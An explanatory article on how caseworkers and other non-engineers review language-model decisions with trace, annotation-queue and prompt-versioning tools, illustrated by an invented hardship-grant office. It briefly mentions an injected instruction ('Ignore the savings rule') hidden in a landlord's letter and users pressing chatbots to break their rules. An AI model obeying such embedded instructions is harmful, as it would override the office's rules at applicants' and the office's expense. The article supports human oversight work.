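# Non-engineers reviewing AI decisions with prompt and output inspection tools

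## What are prompt and output inspection tools, and who reviews with them?

Prompt and output inspection tools are programs that show a person what went into a language model and what came out, one case at a time. A language model is software that has learned to continue whatever text it receives by training on a very large body of text. Organisations use language models to sort applications, summarise interviews, draft letters and prepare approvals. The people who check the results are often nurses, benefits officers, lawyers or product managers who have never written a program. With an inspection tool, they can open one decision, read the instructions the model was given, mark the decision right or wrong, and try the same case with different instructions.

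The tools differ a good deal. Steigerwald, Stieler and colleagues (2026) compared twelve of them in *LLARS*, including LLARS itself, which they designed with online counsellors. Langfuse and Phoenix focus on tracing faults in running systems. Label Studio and Argilla organise the work of people who label outputs, but the outputs have to come from elsewhere. LLARS combines prompt writing, bulk testing and human rating, and a counsellor and a developer can type in the same prompt at the same time.

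### From instructions to a decision

In an invented example, a city office receives 40,000 applications a year for hardship grants, which are one-off payments to residents in sudden financial trouble. For each application, a language model returns one of three labels ("pay", "refuse" or "send to caseworker") and a two-sentence rationale, which is the text the model gives as its reason.

The office's staff write the instructions once, covering who qualifies, which documents count as proof, what to do when the papers conflict, and which labels the model may use. For each applicant, software adds the facts of the case, such as the form, the bank statements and a letter from the landlord. Anthropic's *Use prompt templates and variables*, a guide for developers, calls the instructions fixed content and the facts of the case variable content. A template with marked gaps joins the two, and the filled-in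 template is the prompt. The model continues the prompt a word or part of a word at a time, and the continuation is the output, which here is a label and two sentences.

A rule such as "if savings exceed this sum, refuse" is a sentence in the prompt, not program code. The model applies it, or fails to, through patterns it learned in training. The same prompt can also produce different outputs on different runs, which is why OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide describes getting the desired result as a mix of art and science. Reading the instructions alone therefore doesn't show a reviewer whether the model did what the office asked.

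A small change in wording can change a decision. If someone edits the office's instructions from "a recent loss of income" to "a recent, documented loss of income", the decision for a cleaner whose employer paid her in cash may change from "pay" to "refuse". Inspection tools therefore save each version of the instructions, called a prompt version, so that staff can compare it with others or restore it. In LLARS, a prompt is divided into blocks. LLARS records insertions and deletions separately for each block, so a user can undo a change to one paragraph without affecting the rest.

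The stored record of one run is a trace. A full trace holds the prompt, any documents the system retrieved, any calls the model made to other software (to look up a tax record, say), the output, the name of the model and the time. Engineers determine how much of this a reviewer can read when they set up the recording. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does, has a draft standard for model calls, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. It has separate fields for the model an application requested and the model that answered, along with settings and word-piece counts. Recording the text of the instructions, the input and the output is opt-in and carries a warning that the text probably contains personal data. An office that kept those defaults could have 40,000 traces a year with no text for a caseworker to judge. Once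 engineers switch the text on, someone has to decide which colleagues may read personal data such as applicants' bank statements.

A high-stakes decision is one that seriously affects a person's health, income, job, liberty or legal rights, such as refusing a hardship grant to someone who could lose their flat without it. Models can also influence such decisions without making them. Since April 2026, all asylum caseworkers at the UK Home Office have had a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews. The details come from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. The briefing draws on ministers' answers and freedom-of-information responses. A summary can leave out a fact that would decide the claim, and in the Home Office's pilot 9% of summaries were inaccurate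 or had information missing. The Home Office has refused to release the prompts, so nobody outside can check what the model is instructed to leave out.

### Why people who do not write software do this work

Much of what an organisation controls about such a system is ordinary prose. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which are systems in which a model carries out a task over several steps. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in live or pilot use. Fourteen of the 20 teams used a model without further training and steered it through prompts. In the survey, people wrote the prompts for 79% of the systems, sometimes with a model's help, and only 9% relied on software that optimises prompts automatically. About half the prompts had fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), which is less than a page of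 English and short enough for a benefits officer to read. Some had more than 10,000 tokens, which is closer to a procedures manual.

Hamel Husain is a consultant who has worked with more than thirty companies on AI products. His *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (2025) describes an education company where a specialist in learning design explained her teaching principles to engineers in PowerPoint decks, which the engineers then turned back into English prompts. Husain argues that she could have written and tested the prompts herself, since "prompts are just English". Vocabulary was the main thing that kept her colleagues out. The engineers talked of building "an agent" when the job was to write a prompt, so the learning specialists concluded that they had nothing to contribute. Husain reports the same problem among lawyers, psychologists and doctors. His observation is plausible,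 though his evidence comes from his own client work and he has an interest in the method he recommends.

The other reason is that engineers may not know what a right answer is. An engineer can confirm that the grant system retrieved the bank statement, but deciding whether a regular transfer from a brother counts as income under the grant rules takes a domain expert, someone who knows the subject of the decision, whether or not they know about software. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a twelve-week study of a university team that had this problem while building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The three developers drafted criteria for a good answer from online guides to best practice and found them generic. The project manager told the researchers, "We are not experts in this domain",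 and guessed that criteria from the developers alone would rate six out of ten, against perhaps nine with help from teaching experts. The team then paid experts to revise the criteria in workshops. The scores are one person's estimate and the study covers one team, but the developers themselves said they lacked the knowledge.

This suggests a division of labour, which Husain's site describes in *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* (2025). Engineers look for technical faults, such as a failed search or a broken call to another program. Domain experts and product managers judge the outcome, such as whether an appointment has been made, and the tool should show them the confirmation or email they need to check it.

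Pan and colleagues found that people validated outputs in 74% of the systems for which they had an answer, but only 31 respondents answered, and the figure counts domain experts, operators and end users together. A survey of 27 AI product companies in *AlphaEval* (2026) found that about 70% left testing to developers as a side task, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for a good result. Many organisations have someone check the model's outputs, but far fewer have decided who that should be or what they should look for.

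Engineers still have to set up these tools. According to Langfuse's documentation, engineers must first connect the application and attach identifiers to each trace, and an engineer or administrator defines the scores that reviewers can give. Product managers and domain experts can then replay conversations and work through an annotation queue (a list of traces shown one at a time for labelling) without writing code. Users with the ordinary "Member" role can view the data and add scores but cannot change the project's configuration.

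OpenAI, by contrast, has scheduled its service for saved, reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026. It advises developers to keep prompt versions in their program code and review changes with their usual code review tools. This gives engineers a careful record of every change, but caseworkers are unlikely to look for the instructions there unless the organisation builds a way for them to do so.

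### Before release, before effect, and afterwards

What a reviewer can achieve depends heavily on when the review takes place.

Before release, staff compare prompt versions. The grant office might run the old and new instructions over the same few hundred past applications, see which labels change, and ask caseworkers which version got them right. This comparison could expose the problem with "documented" before it affects any applicant, but it cannot catch mistakes on applications that have not yet arrived. Many teams are also less systematic. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of tasks with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials of different versions on live users.

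A person can read the model's output and approve or override it before the decision takes effect. Review can stop a particular wrong decision only at this stage, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, calls the "critical window" in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Reviewing every output is expensive, however. An office that receives 40,000 applications a year would have to review about 160 every working day, and would lose much of the savings it bought the model for.

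The label "send to caseworker" is meant to direct that effort to the applications that most need it. EDPS gives a similar example of an automated welfare system that should alert an operator when income records contradict what the applicant declared, or when hardship is undocumented. But EDPS lists the expectation that systems will actually hand over such cases as a flawed assumption about oversight. In the grant office, the model decides which applications to hand over. If it misreads a bank statement and returns "refuse", the application never reaches a caseworker unless the office requires a person to read every refusal before it goes out.

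Afterwards, auditors can check a sample of past decisions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests sampling at a defined rate, such as 10%, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. At the grant office, 10% would be 4,000 files a year. According to Open Rights Group, Home Office subject experts checked 0.3% of the asylum summaries that the tool produced between April and July 2026. At the grant office, that rate would be 120 files a year. If an audit shows that the model keeps misreading one kind of payslip, the office can correct the prompt and reopen old cases, but a payment in September can at best compensate the applicant who lost her flat in March.

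Real systems mix these moments. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues runs a system that helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval. The system looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, always in that order. A second language model gives each response a confidence score. Low-confidence cases go to experts, and a random share of high-confidence cases also goes to people as a continuing check. The team needs this check because mistakes only surface later, as a financial loss or a patient still waiting for approval.

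### What human oversight asks for

Regulators group all of this under "human oversight". The EDPS defines it as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and halt the system, and they must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Whether a court would count a review as real is a narrower legal question.

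Inspection tools help with two parts of oversight, understanding and noticing, because they show the instructions, the case and the result to someone who knows the subject. The other two parts, correcting and stopping, depend on arrangements outside the tool. In Langfuse, a reviewer can record the answer the model should have given, and the software stores it and displays it beside the original. But at the grant office, the refusal letter would still go out unless the engineers had made sending it wait for the review and the managers had given the caseworker authority to stop it.

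Even where both are in place, EDPS considers a system's design deficient if the system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and believes such a system should not go into use until someone has fixed it.

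## What does a reviewer see, and how does a review lead to a change?

A caseworker who opens a refused application in an inspection tool sees its trace. Most of the fields below come from OpenTelemetry's draft standard, but the prompt version is an addition that tools such as LLARS attach to each output.

| Field | What a caseworker at the grant office can check |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Whether the rule on savings is there, in the wording the office agreed |
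| Prompt version | Whether this application ran on the current instructions or on last month's |
| Case material | Whether the form, the bank statements and the landlord's letter all reached the model |
| Retrieved documents | Which pages of the grant rules the search found, and how relevant it scored them |
| Calls to other software | Whether the tax lookup used the right person's number, and what came back |
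| Output | Whether the label fits the facts, and whether the rationale mentions anything that isn't in the file |
| Reason for stopping | Whether the model finished its answer or hit a length limit |
| Model requested and model that answered | Whether the office got the model it had tested |
| Settings | How much random variation between runs the office allowed |
| Time | Whether the run came before or after a change in the rules |

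Some of these fields hold less than their names suggest. For a retrieved document, OpenTelemetry specifies at least an identifier and a relevance score, so a caseworker may see "doc_123, 0.95" without the text. Software may also shorten long messages before storing them. A caseworker who sees only half a bank statement can easily blame the model for ignoring a payment that never appeared on her screen, or fail to notice one that the model did ignore. For sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access rules and putting only a reference in the trace, so the caseworker needs permission to open both the trace and the store.

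### Working through a queue

Nobody will read through 40,000 traces, so the tools put a selection into an annotation queue. Datadog's *Annotation Queues*, the manual for a commercial monitoring service, describes two ways to fill one. Staff can pick traces by hand or write a rule that picks a random share of, say, all refusals. A rule can send at most 5% of the matching traces to a queue, pauses once the queue holds 1,000, and does not cover traces from before it was created. If the grant office applied such a rule to all its applications, it would collect 2,000 a year and fill the queue in six months. The 5% limit is half the 10% that the EDPS gives as an example of an audit rate, so staff would have to add the rest by hand to reach that rate.

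In Weave, a Weights & Biases tool, one pane shows the case material and the model's response, and another holds a form. According to the company's guide, reviewers don't need to understand the model or the tracing system. Whoever sets up the queue chooses the questions on the form. Datadog offers yes/no questions, categories, numerical scores and free text, and each answer can include a pass or fail mark and a short explanation. The grant office might ask "Was the label right?", then "If not, what went wrong?" with options such as "misread a document", and leave room for a note. Writing a note, or a corrected output like those in Langfuse's *Annotation Queues*, takes longer than ticking a box, but the person who edits the prompt needs more than "wrong" to know what to change.

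Two caseworkers who judge the same application separately give the office more information than two who confer, and the tools differ in how far they keep reviewers' judgments separate. LangChain's guide *Use annotation queues* explains that a tool called LangSmith lets a manager require several reviewers per case and hides their scores from one another, although everyone can read the comments. Weave alerts a reviewer that a colleague has already judged the item and lets her look up the colleague's answer.

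When reviewers disagree, either a person or the software has to combine their answers. If staff export labels straight from Datadog, the software takes the majority on a yes/no question and counts a tie as "yes". If two caseworkers split over "Was the refusal right?", the exported answer is "yes", and the refusal looks as if both agreed with it. If the question had been "Was the refusal wrong?", the same split would have recorded the refusal as wrong. For categories, Datadog keeps only the options that every reviewer chose, so "pay", "pay" and "refuse" produce an empty answer. The individual answers stay in the record. Alternatively, a person with permission to manage the queue can look at each disagreement in Datadog and save a final answer, which is slower but clearly better for high-stakes decisions.

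Staff can then copy the labelled cases into a test set, a fixed collection of past cases with agreed correct answers. Datadog lets them take the correct answer from the reviewers' labels, the saved final answer or the model's own output. Using the model's output makes sense only for cases a reviewer has passed. Otherwise the office would mark the next prompt version wrong when it corrects an old mistake. In LangSmith, a reviewer can correct the output and add the case to the test set from the same screen.

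Datadog keeps an annotated trace for 90 days after the annotation, or for the customer's normal storage period if that is longer, then deletes the trace and its labels. An office whose applicants have six months to appeal would need to set a longer storage period or keep its own copy.

### Comparing prompt versions

After reviewers find a fault, someone rewrites the prompt, and the office needs to see what the rewrite does. The simplest screen compares the old and new text. According to Langfuse's *Prompt Version Control*, the software numbers every version and can show the differences between any two. The label "production" marks the version the live system uses. Staff release a new version by moving the label to it, and undo the release by moving the label back. None of this takes any code, so a person can change the rule for thousands of applicants with a few clicks. Administrators can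 lock the label so that ordinary members cannot move it, but only on an enterprise plan or with a paid add-on.

A text comparison would show the grant office that someone had added the word "documented", but not which applicants the word affects. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from Spotify, warn that even switching from paragraphs to bullet points or changing the punctuation can noticeably alter a model's output. So the office also has to compare the outputs from before and after the change.

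For *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024), Gero, Swoopes and colleagues interviewed eight people who worked with language models, including two doctors and three start-up founders or chief technology officers. All eight read outputs themselves. Many pasted them into spreadsheets, and one founder printed a thousand and read them on paper. The researchers then built screens that show many outputs in a grid and highlight the words found in only one of them, or the sentences that serve the same purpose in each. In a study with 24 people and eight longer case studies, participants made comparisons they had previously thought too difficult.

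Commercial tools now have simpler versions of this. Mayerhofer (2025) announced in *Annotation Support in Experiment Compare View* that Langfuse users could score and comment on outputs without leaving the side-by-side screen. LangSmith shows two outputs side by side, and the reviewer marks A as better, B as better or the two as equal on each criterion.

A product manager who spent a week on the new version will probably want it to win, which is a good reason to hide which version produced which output. LangChain's guide to the side-by-side queue doesn't mention hiding the source or shuffling the two sides. For comparisons that developers run from code, LangSmith has a setting that randomises the order, but it is off by default.

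### LLARS and its blind ratings

Steigerwald and colleagues built LLARS to hide the source from raters. A counsellor and a developer can draft a prompt in its shared editor, then fill the gaps in the template with sample values and send it to a model with one click to see roughly how the prompt works.

They then choose prompts, models and cases, and LLARS runs every combination. For example, 50 email threads from counselling, two prompts and two models produce 200 outputs. The software estimates the cost beforehand and can pause the job if it goes over a budget. It tags each output with its source case, prompt version, model and settings, but hides the tags from the raters and shows them the outputs in random order. Raters can score the outputs on scales, choose between pairs, or sort them into ordered groups from best to worst. Users liked sorting most. LLARS then reconnects the ratings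 to the tags and shows how often each combination of model and prompt reached the top group. In one project, five professionals and a language model each rated 253 email subject lines from 11 models to find out how small a model could be and still do the job.

Even with blind rating, a counsellor who helped write two prompt versions will soon guess which one produced each output if only one of them asks for short sentences. Blind rating still makes favouritism harder, and it takes very little effort.

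While ratings come in, LLARS calculates how far the raters agree. One of the statistics it can show is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means that raters disagree more than chance would predict. The correction for chance matters most when nearly all cases get the same label. Suppose two caseworkers read 100 refusals, and each marks 95 as correct and 5 as wrong. They give the same answer on 92 refusals, but agree that a refusal was wrong in only one case. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would have differed on about 9.5 cases. They actually differed on 8, so alpha is about 1 − 8/9.5, or 0.16.

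The statistic also works with more than two raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which a gap of three points should count for more than a gap of one. It doesn't measure whether caseworkers are right, since two people who learned the same mistaken reading of the savings rule will agree perfectly. A low value is a reason to look at the disputed cases, because the cause may be a careless rater or a rule that reasonable people read differently.

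LLARS counts language models as raters too, and owners can view agreement among people only, models only or both. The figure for people is worth checking separately, because agreement among several models could hide disagreement among the counsellors.

Steigerwald and colleagues interviewed six domain experts and three developers who worked in online counselling. The domain experts found the rating screen easy to understand and said that trying prompts on a model gave them a feel for how to word a task. Both groups liked having one workspace, which "finally enabled us to work together". The paper concludes that LLARS saves considerable time, but nine interviews can't establish that. Nobody timed the work or compared LLARS with a spreadsheet or a rival tool, and the interviewees came from the field the tool was built for. The interviews are good evidence that counsellors can use the software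 and like it, but they didn't test whether counsellors who use it catch more bad replies or end up with better prompts.

### Showing a case the way a caseworker knows it

A standard trace screen suits the engineers who built the system. In Datadog's conversation view, for example, a reviewer has to switch on "system messages" to see the instructions. Practitioners often recommend building a separate screen for domain experts. hamel.dev's *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends making an email look like an email, putting lesser details in expandable sections, and showing how much is left with a counter ("45 of 100"). On Langfuse's site, Abedraba's *Vibe Coding a Custom Annotation UI* (2025) also argues for a separate screen, because people who review mortgage applications have no use for engineers' timing records. Abedraba built his own in an afternoon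 with AI coding tools, on top of Langfuse's existing storage.

For the grant office, this might mean a screen that shows the application form, the bank statements in their usual format, and the draft refusal letter as the applicant would receive it. The idea sounds sensible, though both writers warn against too much customization because someone has to maintain the extra software. But they are drawing on their experience as practitioners, and Abedraba is promoting a product. Neither reports a test of whether reviewers make better judgments with a tailored screen.

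Some of the advice could make reviews less careful. hamel.dev also suggests showing an automatic evaluator's verdict next to the trace. This saves time, but a caseworker who sees "pass" before she has read the file may not read it closely. Whoever chooses which details to fold away also decides what most reviewers will never look at. If the retrieved grant rules are in a closed section, a caseworker may miss that the model was using last year's edition.

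### An early loop, in content moderation

Companies that moderate online content were early to connect these steps. In August 2023, OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) described a procedure for the staff who write moderation policy:

1. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small set of examples themselves.
2. GPT-4 reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
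3. The experts look at the disagreements, ask GPT-4 for its reasons, and clarify the guideline where it was ambiguous.
4. They repeat the comparison until they are satisfied.

Search Engine Journal reported an example from the post in which a person had labelled a text as promoting non-violent harm, while GPT-4 found no violation of the policy on illicit behaviour. The experts could then look at where the definition was unclear. OpenAI claimed that the method cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. The Decoder reported that GPT-4 was about as accurate as lightly trained moderators, but that well-trained moderators beat it in every area tested, often by a small margin.

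The policy experts change a written rule and don't need to program. One weakness of the procedure is that they rewrite the guideline to fit a small set of examples, then stop when the model agrees with them on those same examples. Palla and colleagues add that the older method, in which moderators labelled thousands of examples to train a model, spread the risk of error. One misread example had little effect, whereas one badly worded sentence in a prompt applies to every case.

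Since then, companies have built models for this way of working. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download. Given a written policy and a piece of content, they return a decision with reasoning. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) lists "policy crafters" among the intended users and suggests running a revised policy on content before release to find overly broad definitions. It also advises them to avoid words like "generally" and to send ambiguous cases to a person. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens, about a page, did best in early tests. Even so, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

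*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) argues that people may reword community rules to stop the model from misapplying them, until the rules become whatever the model can apply. It also argues that volunteers who no longer decide cases lose the knowledge they need to write good rules. The paper contains no experiment, but both effects are plausible at a grant office, where the caseworkers who correct the prompt learned the rules by deciding applications. It concludes that models should only assist human decisions, and that people need a way to contest the result.

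### One refused application, from trace to new prompt

The cleaner whose employer paid her in cash applies for a grant in early March. She explains on her form that the employer stopped calling in February, and her landlord's letter gives her three weeks to pay. Using version 12 of the prompt, the one with "documented" in it, the model returns "refuse". The rationale reads: "The applicant has not documented a recent loss of income. Her bank statements show no wages before or after February." The office sends her the refusal letter the same day.

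A rule sends 5% of refusals to a queue, and hers is among them. The caseworker who opens it sees that the rationale is accurate, since the statements show no wages. But she knows the office accepts a signed statement from people paid in cash, and the prompt doesn't mention this. She marks the label wrong and notes: "Cash worker. We should have asked for a signed statement." A second caseworker marks it right, because the file contains no signed statement.

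The team leader who manages the queue resolves the tie by reading both notes and choosing "send to caseworker". The application then goes into a test set of 300 cases with that as its expected answer. Without the team leader's decision, an export would count the tie as a "yes" and store the refusal as correct.

The team leader and a product manager then write version 13. It keeps the word "documented" but adds that a signed statement counts as proof for cash workers, and that the model should return "send to caseworker" if the statement is missing. They run both versions on the test set, which gives 600 outputs. The labels differ on 14 applications. Two caseworkers who had no part in the rewrite read those 14 pairs in random order, without version numbers, and prefer the new label in 11. In the other three, version 13 sends people with ordinary payslips to a caseworker for no good reason.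 The team decides that 11 against 3 is enough to justify the change, though this is partly a statistical question. An administrator then moves the production label to version 13.

From then on, cash workers who apply get a better decision, but the cleaner's refusal still stands. The review loop doesn't reopen her case, because the queue, the test set and the new version all concern the prompt. Someone has to correct her decision outside the tool, through the office's ordinary procedure, and search for the other cash workers whom version 12 refused. The sample would have included about 5% of them, and the traces of the rest may expire before anyone looks.

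### What the trace leaves out

The caseworker found the mistake because the form mentioned cash. If the form had only asked for the employer's name and monthly wages, the cleaner might have left the second box empty, and the trace would have shown an applicant with no income to lose. A trace contains what the office's software sent to the model, but not what the applicant would have told a person who asked, or the second page of a letter that someone forgot to scan. A reviewer can notice that something is missing only if she knows what such a file usually includes.

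The office's trace doesn't cover everything that shaped the answer either. Neumann and colleagues describe a "prompt stack", in which instructions from the model's developer take priority over those from the organisation using it. Any instructions the developer adds don't appear among the ones the grant office sent.

An ordinary trace also leaves out the model's internal computation. To produce each word of its output, a model carries out billions of arithmetic operations on numbers it learned in training, and the trace stores none of them. Palla and colleagues call these workings largely opaque, and describe prompt writing as trial and error for that reason. Storing the numbers wouldn't help a caseworker, who couldn't interpret them. Some traces include step-by-step reasoning, but the model generates that text too, and it may not match how the model reached its answer.

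The trace ends when the model returns its label, so it doesn't record whether the cleaner appealed, borrowed the rent or lost the flat. The office could match application numbers with appeals or the city's eviction records, but it would have to set this up itself and have a legal basis. Without that link, reviewers can check whether a refusal followed the rules as they understand them, but not whether the rules and refusals are leaving people homeless.

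## What can reviewers without engineering training judge, and where do they go wrong?

Fixing the fault behind the cleaner's refusal took three skills. A caseworker had to see that "refuse" was the wrong label, then work out why the model had returned it, and someone had to write a better prompt. The evidence differs for each skill. People who know the subject can often spot a wrong output. They can explain some errors, mainly those that come from a missing rule. They struggle most with rewriting and testing the prompt, as do many programmers.

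### Judging whether an output is right

Some of the best evidence on lay reviewers involves a system with no prompt. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues asked 17 people without technical training to audit Perspective API, a widely used program that scores online comments for toxicity. *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes the steps. Each auditor first rated about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". A tool called IndieLabel used these ratings to predict how that person would rate a much larger set, and showed where its predictions differed from Perspective API's scores. The auditor then chose topics, read the comments where the two differed and wrote a report for the developers. An audit of several topics took about half an hour.

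The auditors found the same kinds of problems that technical experts had found, along with others that earlier audits had largely missed. Perspective API let veiled hate through and flagged slurs that the communities they once targeted have reclaimed. Many of these findings came from the auditors' own experience, which a technical expert may not share.

IndieLabel gave these auditors more help than a caseworker gets from a random queue, because it directed them to comments they were likely to dispute. They also used their own opinions as the standard. That is reasonable for toxicity, which has no official definition, but a caseworker has to apply the grant rules even when she disagrees with them.

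When the standard is vague, reviewers can read the same outputs and still reach different verdicts. In *ChainForge*, Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) tested a visual tool for comparing prompts and models with 21 people, most of them from computing, engineering or the natural sciences. Everyone read the same outputs from three models that had rewritten four blunt emails. They were asked to choose the model that returned only the email and made it sound very professional. Eight people chose PaLM 2, seven GPT-4 and six Claude 2. One participant praised PaLM 2 for its long emails, while another rejected it because they were too long. The researchers deliberately picked a task with no single best answer, so the result is more relevant to a vague criterion such as "sudden financial trouble" than to a precise rule such as "savings must be below this sum".

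People also judge some simple properties badly. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that reviewers did not trust their own grades on properties such as word count, which a few lines of code can check exactly. At the grant office, software should add up the savings, and the caseworker should decide whether the brother's transfers belong in the total.

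### Finding the cause

There is less direct evidence on diagnosis, but a recent study shows why it is hard. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, followed 87 people working in higher education who took an online course on AI. The participants built 214 chatbots on Playlab, where chatbot authors write instructions in plain language instead of code. The researchers analysed the instructions and more than 17,000 messages from the educators, their colleagues and the eventual users.

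Chatbots commonly failed by giving students the answer. In 92% of these failures, the prompt already contained a rule against it, so an educator reading the prompt would have nothing obvious to add. Users also ran into hidden messages and timeouts, which the platform caused and nobody could have traced to the prompt's wording.

The cleaner's case was easier because the prompt left out a rule that the caseworker knew. If the prompt had mentioned signed statements and the model had ignored that sentence, she could have reported the error but couldn't have told from the text alone why it happened. Engineers often can't tell either. In the teaching chatbot team that Szymanski and colleagues studied, the technical lead used a language model to score answers, found that an unrelated addition to the prompt could shift the scores, and called it "kind of a black box".

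It is therefore reasonable to ask a caseworker what is wrong with a decision and whether the prompt covers that problem. If it does, she and an engineer need to investigate together.

### Rewriting the prompt

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study of this skill, describes how people who were not AI experts tried to design a chatbot that behaved like a professional chef. The participants wrote instructions as they would for another person, and they drew general conclusions from single outputs. According to Shankar and colleagues, they rejected potentially good prompts after one failure, even though the tool let them test systematically. Xiao and colleagues cite the same study for the opposite mistake, trusting a prompt after one success. A team leader at the grant office would make this second mistake if he saw version 13 handle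 the cleaner's application correctly and released it that afternoon.

Better tools helped with some of this. Arawjo and colleagues saw people begin with quick experiments, then run a small test with some automatic scoring, and finally refine a prompt against a settled test. About half the lab participants, especially those with little experience, never got beyond the quick experiments. Thirteen of the 21 made only small changes to their starting prompt. One of the two participants who had never programmed was so lost after the introductory video that he asked, "what language am I in?" With a researcher on hand, he went on to compare how well different models wrote culturally appropriate stories about Native Alaskans. Programming skill did not guarantee good testing. One self-rated Python expert built an elaborate test and then ran only a single prompt through it.

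*PromptAid* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that suggests alternative words, paraphrases and examples for a prompt, and shows how each version does on 20 items. Ten people used both PromptAid and a plain text box to improve prompts that sorted news articles by topic. All ten preferred PromptAid, and they reported less mental effort and more confidence in their prompts. But these "non-experts" were graduate students in computer science, who are a poor guide to how nurses or benefits officers would manage. The statistical tests also compared participants' ratings of the two tools, and people can feel more confident without having written a better prompt. In one of the paper's worked examples, replacing "label" with "topic" raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, a difference of two articles out of 20.

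Language models have improved a lot since these experiments, so the 2026 study is a useful check on whether the old mistakes persist. It followed trained people building something for their own work. Excluding unedited templates, every prompt told the chatbot what to do, and 71% set at least one limit. Only about 10% addressed the risk that the model would make things up, and under 2% mentioned confidentiality.

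The course's template seems to have strongly influenced what people wrote. It had places for a role, the context and the steps to follow, and close to 90% of prompts included each of these. The course also taught people to include worked examples, but the template had no place for them, and only 31% of prompts had any. If an office wants caseworkers to write down exceptions such as the one for cash workers, a box labelled "exceptions" might help more than another hour of training. However, the template may not account for the whole difference, because naming a role is also easier than writing a good example.

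The educators did little testing. The median educator held three conversations while testing, and for 61% of the tested chatbots, all testing took place on a single day before release. Only 14% of the chatbots showed signs of repeated testing and revision. Thirty-six chatbots reached real users, so Xiao and colleagues could compare what the educators had tried with what users later did. The educators had tried 91% of the ordinary kinds of use. But users also tried to get around the rules, for example by pressing for answers or asking the chatbot to write their assignments. The researchers counted 23 combinations of a chatbot and a type of misuse, and the educators had tested only six (26%).

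This is likely because teachers test with a cooperative student in mind. A caseworker might likewise test a prompt with tidy, honest applications and never try a landlord's letter containing the sentence "Ignore the savings rule." The study had no comparison group of engineers, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from a lack of technical training. Chatbots that their builders had tested more did not fail less often, but 36 chatbots are too few to settle that point.

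### Writing down what counts as right

An expert can judge one case without putting her standard into words. But someone has to state that standard if she wants colleagues to judge the same way, or wants an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's outputs) to check thousands of cases.

Szymanski and colleagues closely studied experts attempting this. From June to August 2025, the first author worked on the chatbot team, observed its work for 70.8 hours, and read its messages and documents. The researchers also interviewed the three developers, the project's main stakeholder and several of the teaching experts.

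In three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, the experts were asked to revise the criteria for an LLM judge, but they repeatedly started judging the chatbot instead. One needed a minute "to figure out what we were actually doing". Sample scores with the LLM judge's explanations helped them understand. Their edits stayed small, at least partly because the workshops didn't let them change a criterion and immediately see new scores. One expert asked for this kind of live editing.

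The experts tired of repetitive work. To collect examples of good advice, the team paid 18 experts by the hour to type replies to a simulated lecturer, which produced more than 130 conversations. One expert could manage only two or three at a time because the problems were repetitive, and so picked the more interesting ones. Someone who does the same with a review queue will leave the dull files unread, even though they can contain wrong refusals. When the team later asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, they had to read each conversation, decide which criteria applied, and justify every score. This soon proved too tedious, and the developers took over because they believed the workshops had taught them how experts would judge. They may have been right, but they had originally brought in experts because they lacked the knowledge themselves. The counsellors who tried LLARS found its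 rating screen easy to understand, so a better-designed task might reduce the problem.

Some experts also worried about how their knowledge would be used. "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks," said one, who half expected the system to take over the job. A caseworker who suspects that her notes will help to replace her has a similar reason to write less. The developers used the experts' conversations as models for 1,000 synthetic ones, which made it hard to tell whose advice was in the chatbot. The experts accepted this largely because they trusted their university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a company. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms state how a team will use such contributions.

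Nobody measured whether the experts' criteria led to a better chatbot, so the study is more useful as a list of what can go wrong when busy people do this work.

### Criteria drift

Even a willing expert with a good tool may be unable to write the standard for judging outputs in advance. Shankar and colleagues watched nine professionals check a model's attempts to name up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria, many of them suggested by a language model, and marked outputs as good or bad. Marking the outputs led them to change the criteria they were using, which the researchers call criteria drift.

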